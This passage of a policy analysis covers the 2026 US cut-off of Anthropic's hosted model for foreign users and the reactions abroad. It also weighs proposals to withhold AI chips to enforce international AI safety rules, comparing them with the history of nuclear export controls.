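| Effect of a cut-off | Installed chips keep working | All use stops | Existing copies keep working |
| Time until serious harm | Months or years | Hours | Longer, as the copy falls behind newer models |
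| Whose cooperation Washington needs | Chip companies and several allied governments | One American company | It cannot recall existing copies |
| Main replacement | Huawei chips, in small numbers | Another model, often the same day | None needed at first |

The model block stopped people in the middle of their work, and some British business owners reported disruption, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. By contrast, an 18-day ban on chip sales would hardly have affected a working data centre.

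The block also cut off American customers, because Anthropic had no way to tell them from foreigners. With chips, Washington can refuse one country and still sell to its neighbour. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Because the block did so much harm at home, it fits Fishman's idea of a real chokepoint poorly. If Anthropic could quickly verify nationality, Washington could keep a future block in place for longer with less harm to Americans.

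Hosted models are easier to replace than chips. Most customers could switch immediately to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, losing only the difference in quality. They had a good outside option, in the economic model's terms, so threatening to withdraw one AI model gives Washington little leverage. A threat to withdraw every leading American model would be much more serious, because the good substitutes in June were mostly American.

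A government that wants protection from such a threat can run an open model at home, as G42 did with Alibaba's Qwen, but open models may become scarcer. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* notes that Meta kept a recent model closed for safety reasons and that Alibaba has signalled a similar move.

### What foreign politicians said, and what governments did

European politicians reacted strongly. Within four days, Nolan (2026) had collected many of their statements in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

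- In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security.
- In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it.
- The Finnish MEP Aura Salla said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could end overnight.
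- The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed that the EU pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe, according to Kerry. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in Canada and the Netherlands also raised concerns. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026), in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, found that the block revived the debate in India too. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, foreign reactions were mainly about Washington's power to switch a model off and much less about whether the model was dangerous.

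Most of these speakers did not control a budget, and several were in opposition or preparing for elections. The large programmes that could look like responses to the block were already under way. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The package includes Chips Act 2.0 and a law meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity. It envisages €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the financing is not confirmed. The EU's AI gigafactories and the second phase of India's chip programme also predated the block.

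Nolan's article, published four days after the block, mentions that the French AI company Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. Those talks had almost certainly begun before the block. The European governments that had moved some public services off Microsoft's products had almost certainly started before it too.

No government is known to have approved a new budget, cancelled an American AI contract or switched to an open model because of the June block. Some may have done so quietly, and public budgets often take a year or more to change. The block may also have helped existing plans survive. Virkkunen's remark would be useful in negotiating the EU's next budget, but it is not evidence that the Commission changed what it intended to buy.

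### The comparison with Snowden

Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting data from American internet companies. President Barack Obama told Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers looked for European providers, and Angela Merkel called for a European internet. The Obama administration later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but distrust lasted. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

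Kerry argues that the Anthropic order treated allies as adversaries in the same way. The comparison holds for distrust, but it gives less support to the idea that the United States will lose leverage. After Snowden's disclosures, European anger led to court cases and new rules, but customers mostly stayed. More than a decade later, the EU still relies on foreign companies for about 70% of its cloud computing.

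The June order also used a different kind of power from the surveillance Snowden revealed. Most users never notice surveillance, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, but they noticed the order immediately because it was a chokepoint that cut off their access. That gives companies a stronger practical reason to arrange a backup, though the backup could easily be another American model.

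### Counting sovereign AI projects

Kerry wrote that some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. The closest match to these figures is an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its first version had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift, a newsletter by one of the index's creators. Kerry may have used an earlier version or another count. The index's figures dated from January 2026, so they could not reflect the June block.

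CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) raises the total to 184 projects in 67 countries and the EU. Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months. The data end in June, less than three weeks after Lutnick's letter, so they cannot show its effect. The surge came before the letter, and in February CNAS (2026) had already described countries hedging against the chance that Washington would restrict access.

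The count is also a weak measure of independence. The method in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts data and model projects with as little as $250,000 of public money, as well as announced projects that may never happen. One of the larger entries, Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud, has a budget of $3.54 billion and runs on Oracle's cloud with Nvidia chips.

Based on figures in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, American companies are partners in about half of the infrastructure and model projects, and Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects that name no foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April, although some may have one they don't disclose.

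Models offer more independence than data centres do. About 40% of the model projects now train a model from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign ones. These models are far behind the best, but some are good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's models. Three-fifths of the foreign models that projects adapt are American. Chinese models were rare before 2025, but projects in six countries now adapt them.

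### Whether foreign use of American models fell

Foreign use of Fable 5 fell to zero for 18 days, but there is no public evidence of a lasting fall in foreign use of American models. There is also no good evidence that use held steady, because no published data series compares it before and after June. A customer who added Mistral or Qwen as a backup but kept using Claude would hardly affect sales figures, but would lose less in another block.

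Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing before the order. If its published accounts separate American from foreign sales, they could show whether foreign growth slowed after June and whether customers who left in those weeks came back.

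## Withholding chips to enforce AI safety rules on third countries

Several researchers and politicians want to use chip supply to make countries accept limits on dangerous AI. A government would lose access to chips if it refused to regulate its AI companies or allowed them to train a forbidden model. The proposed limits range from broad public safety rules to a ban on superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

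### The proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would inspect how well each country regulates its AI companies and certify the countries that meet common standards. Certified countries could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries and refuse to import products that rely on AI from them. The idea comes partly from aviation, where the United States can bar another country's airlines if that country falls short of international safety standards.

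Withholding chips from a country that breaks the rules means losing sales, so each government would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept selling chips to uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. They concede that if one large market left the scheme, others might follow.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) focuses more on terrorists and other "rogue actors" than on governments with weak laws. It proposes tracking AI chips as states track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences naming each buyer, and inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with the records. New firmware could also shut down a chip if it crossed a border without permission or its authorisation expired. A third country could then lose the use of chips it already owned.

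The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to inspectors. The United States and China would run the system through a council, and each would have a veto.

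Under the draft treaty, chip sales to members would be approved by default and sales to everyone else denied. Non-members would also need special permission to buy ordinary chips made on 28-nanometre or newer processes, including the processors in phones and many cars. Staying out of the treaty could therefore damage a country's wider economy as well as its AI companies.

Politicians and AI companies took up similar ideas in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking tools with each other and deny them to adversaries. Any country willing to meet the coalition's standards could join. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes safety laws. The bill, the *Artificial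 Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the moratorium, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*.

| Proposal | Who controls supply | What outsiders lose | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certified countries that make chips or their inputs | AI chips, and markets for products that use AI | Open trade, help with inspections, shared benefits of AI |
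| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chip-exporting states, through licences | AI chips, possibly including ones already installed | Fewer licences for buyers with good records |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | AI chips, chipmaking tools and most other modern chips | Chips under inspection, and assurance that rivals obey too |
| Amodei | A coalition of democracies | Chips and chipmaking tools | Free trade in both, and mutual defence |
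| Sanders | The United States | American hardware for AI | Permission to buy it |

A later bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, September 2026), drops the test of comparable laws. Under the bill, American policy would be to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The sponsors' summary does not specify which countries would lose chips or how they could get them back.

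### If the United States and China enforced the rules together

If Washington and Beijing agreed to withhold chips from the same countries, those countries would lose the second supplier that hedging depends on. Malaysia, for example, could no longer respond to an American demand by considering an order from Huawei.

The economic model's formula gives a rough estimate of how much Beijing's participation would strengthen the threat. For a country that gets 90% of its AI chips from American companies, 9% from Huawei and 1% from elsewhere, the logarithm that measures power is 2.30 if Washington acts alone and 4.61 if Beijing joins it. The threat doubles despite Huawei's small share because Huawei was almost the country's only alternative to American suppliers. In practice the gain would be smaller today, since Huawei has few chips to export, and larger around 2030 if its output grows as Epoch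 AI's optimistic case suggests.

Joint enforcement would also give every excluded state a stronger reason to make its own chips, since its only other option would be a supplier outside the agreement. Even governments with nothing to fear from the safety rules might worry that the two largest powers would use the same controls to enforce other demands. CSIS similarly argued about the AI Diffusion Rule that countries that tolerated controls aimed at China might reconsider once they could imagine being targeted themselves.

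The first effect would be immediate and the second would take years, so joint control should work well at first. How long it kept working would depend on which other countries took part. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all stayed in, an excluded country would have to recreate the work of all four, but if one left, the excluded countries would gain a partner with decades of experience.

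Scher and colleagues would start with a two-member council because fewer members can decide faster, though they expect it might admit other states with leverage over AI. But the Dutch government would then have to enforce decisions it had no vote on, which is what it already objects to in the MATCH Act. Taiwan could follow its nuclear precedent. It is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

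### What happened when Washington and Moscow restricted nuclear exports

Rival powers have run a joint supply cartel before. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. The next year seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export guidelines in 1978. Buyers of listed equipment had to accept international inspections of it, and suppliers promised restraint in selling plants that could make bomb material. In 1992 the group began requiring most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors.

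Many developing countries resented these rules as the work of a cartel of rich states that withheld technology the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them for peaceful use. Indian officials later called the system "nuclear apartheid". Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, so India finished a half-built Canadian reactor by itself, then built more using a modified version of the design. It also learned to make its own heavy water.

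This independence left India short of nuclear power. It had planned for 10,000 megawatts of capacity by 2000 but had less than 3,000 by then, and in 2008 a uranium shortage kept its reactors running at about half capacity. The restrictions held back India's civilian industry much more than its weapons programme, which needed far less material. India tested several more bombs in 1998.

Argentina and Brazil also developed uranium enrichment in secret, and announced it in 1983 and 1987. Argentina explained its plant partly as a response to American restrictions on fuel. But both had military governments that saw each other as rivals, so they might have pursued enrichment anyway. Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972, before the suppliers first met. When France, under American pressure, cancelled the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium, Pakistan concentrated on enrichment, using stolen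 Dutch designs and parts bought separately from European companies.

Several countries did give up nuclear weapons or work that could have led to them. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their plans, but the United States was threatening to withdraw military protection as well as nuclear supplies. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors in 1991, after both had returned to civilian rule. South Africa dismantled its six bombs as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. In most of these cases, export controls probably delayed the programs until politics changed, and were not enough on their own.

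South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea are the only countries known to have built their first nuclear weapon since 1974. *Superintelligence Strategy* says export controls helped make catastrophes from such weapons rare. That is plausible, but alliances and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also discouraged countries from trying to build them.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group became less united when its members had something to gain. In 2001 Russia sold India reactor fuel over the objections of nearly every other member. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main rule at the United States' urging. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its weapons, and the United States gained a potential market and a closer partner against China. A large country excluded from a chip agreement could reasonably expect a similar exemption if it held out long enough.

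### Where chips differ from nuclear material

Advanced chips are much harder to make domestically than nuclear bomb material. Many countries have uranium, and Pakistan showed that a fairly poor state can enrich it. No country makes leading AI processors without foreign machines or parts. Plutonium also stays usable for generations, while chips become outdated within a few years, so a member that broke the rules would soon miss its next delivery.

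Other differences between chips and nuclear technology favour the country under pressure. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it, but the same processor can run a hospital's records or train a forbidden model. Almost every industry wants AI chips, so refusing them would offend more people than refusing enrichment equipment did, and smugglers would have more customers. People can also use chips remotely from another country, which is impossible with uranium.

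Enforcement would therefore depend on knowing how chips are used after they are sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that American export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip and for what, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted users from renting equivalent computing power. It finds that the controls alone provide none of these abilities. The November 2026 rule tries to address renting but still relies on companies to know their customers.

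*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares technical ways to verify and enforce agreements through hardware, but sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Sovereignty is likely to be the hardest of these issues for third countries. A remote switch makes rules easier to enforce, but it also gives governments a new reason to want chips without one.

### What might limit the backlash

A credible promise of chip supply would give countries less reason to build their own chips, as the economic model's argument for restraint suggests. None of the proposals makes this promise without conditions. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for receiving chips but probably not sufficient, so a certified country could still be refused them. The draft treaty favours chip sales to members but lets the council cap world production. It also requires American and Chinese consent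 for every transfer of chipmaking tools, so members would have little chance of making their own chips.

Nuclear suppliers responded to a similar fear by helping to set up a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which the IAEA can sell to members whose supply fails for political reasons. A reserve of AI chips would be out of date within a few years, so a better guarantee might be spare capacity at data centres in several member countries, under contracts that no single government could cancel. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes subsidies to attract poorer countries. Development banks could pay for chips with built-in controls for use in health care, education and farm advice, where the benefits are easy to see.

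Publishing the rules would also help, since the June 2026 cut-off showed how alarming a secretly drafted order can be. But safety rules may have to change quickly. Under the draft treaty, an official could tighten the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would need the council's approval to last beyond 30 days. This seems a reasonable compromise, though companies would find it hard to plan around.

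The proposals differ most over who decides. Trager and colleagues want a board that includes countries without advanced AI industries and guards against political misuse. They would also let countries delegate inspections to the new organisation, so small states would not have to pay for their own agencies. Wider membership slows decisions but gives governments a reason besides chips to stay.

Countries would probably accept a ban on a few dangerous activities more readily than a long list of conditions. Under the Sanders bill, the US would judge foreign laws against American laws that do not exist yet. Those American laws would have to cover job losses, the climate and union employment as well as safety. The coalition Amodei proposes would require members to reject AI-powered repression and would help defend them militarily. Both proposals may contain good policies, but the added terms make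 withholding chips look less like a safety measure.

Even a narrow test of whether countries' laws are comparable would be hard to apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions cover similar subjects with very different kinds of rules. Of the 17 that define which models they regulate, only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold. Inspectors could avoid much of this difficulty by judging the results of the laws instead of their wording. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar approach, modelled on the international body that assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

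### How control can erode without a new chip factory

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A single invention can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

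Better algorithms would quickly weaken a limit based on chips. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. After three years of algorithmic progress at the estimated rate, they could train an equally capable model in 27 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms. Withholding chips could punish a country that allowed such research, but the results could still spread in a published paper or an email.

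Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that gains in AI efficiency have already made chips a poor chokepoint, with DeepSeek's competitive, cheap models as its main example. But DeepSeek still needed Nvidia hardware for training, which weakens the example. Efficiency gains also help the countries with the most chips, because they can use the savings to train better models. Chip controls can therefore remain useful for years as a way to stay ahead of a rival.

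Safety rules are more vulnerable because a country that reaches a dangerous capability late is still dangerous, even if others have something better by then.

Open models are another gap in chip controls. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained above the draft treaty's limit, and many were free to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, and would only limit further training. Withholding chips could still reduce how many copies a country can run. That would help if the danger comes from millions of AI systems working at once, but not if a single copy can help someone make a weapon.

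Installed chips are a problem because an outsider could keep using them in secret. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Reliable remote controls might take two to five years to develop, and somebody would still have to find the installed chips to add the controls to them.

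Chatham House recommends combining limits on training with controls on who can use advanced models and for what. This would make evasion harder, though controls on use work only for models that a company hosts. Chatham House also advises countries friendly to Washington to diversify their technology so that no single state controls every layer. That would end Washington's ability to impose safety rules alone, though shared rules might survive if the new suppliers joined them.

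### Could temporary leverage be enough?

The eventual failure of chip controls may not matter if the dangerous period lasts only a few years. ICLE, an American law and economics institute, finds that the case for strict controls on China depends on AI changing the world within two to three years. While the Diffusion Rule was pending, Anthropic argued that powerful AI might arrive by 2027 and that the controls would give the most leverage if applied immediately. The company stands to gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but its forecast looks more plausible now than it did then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a sharp acceleration in AI progress since the summer and wants to slow it so that safety work can catch up.

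The same reasoning could apply to safety rules. Europe does not expect even pilot production of advanced AI chips before 2030, and a joint agreement would cover Huawei. If suppliers cut off a country in 2027, it would probably get few new chips for at least three years. That could be long enough to test a dangerous generation of models or to negotiate a more permanent system.

Scher and colleagues think the halt they want may have to last decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computing needed for a given model would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. Chip controls could therefore support a halt lasting decades only if the restrictions on research also held.

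If excluded countries believed that the restrictions would end on a fixed date, some might wait instead of building their own chip factories. The MATCH Act would expire after five years, but Congress could renew it, and members of a chip coalition would also be tempted to extend their restrictions. If the danger from AI lasted longer than expected, the coalition would need leverage just as the first new factories were opening. If the danger passed quickly, those factories might still survive on subsidies, unless cheap foreign chips returned soon enough to ruin them, as falling rare-earth prices ruined the mining company Molycorp.
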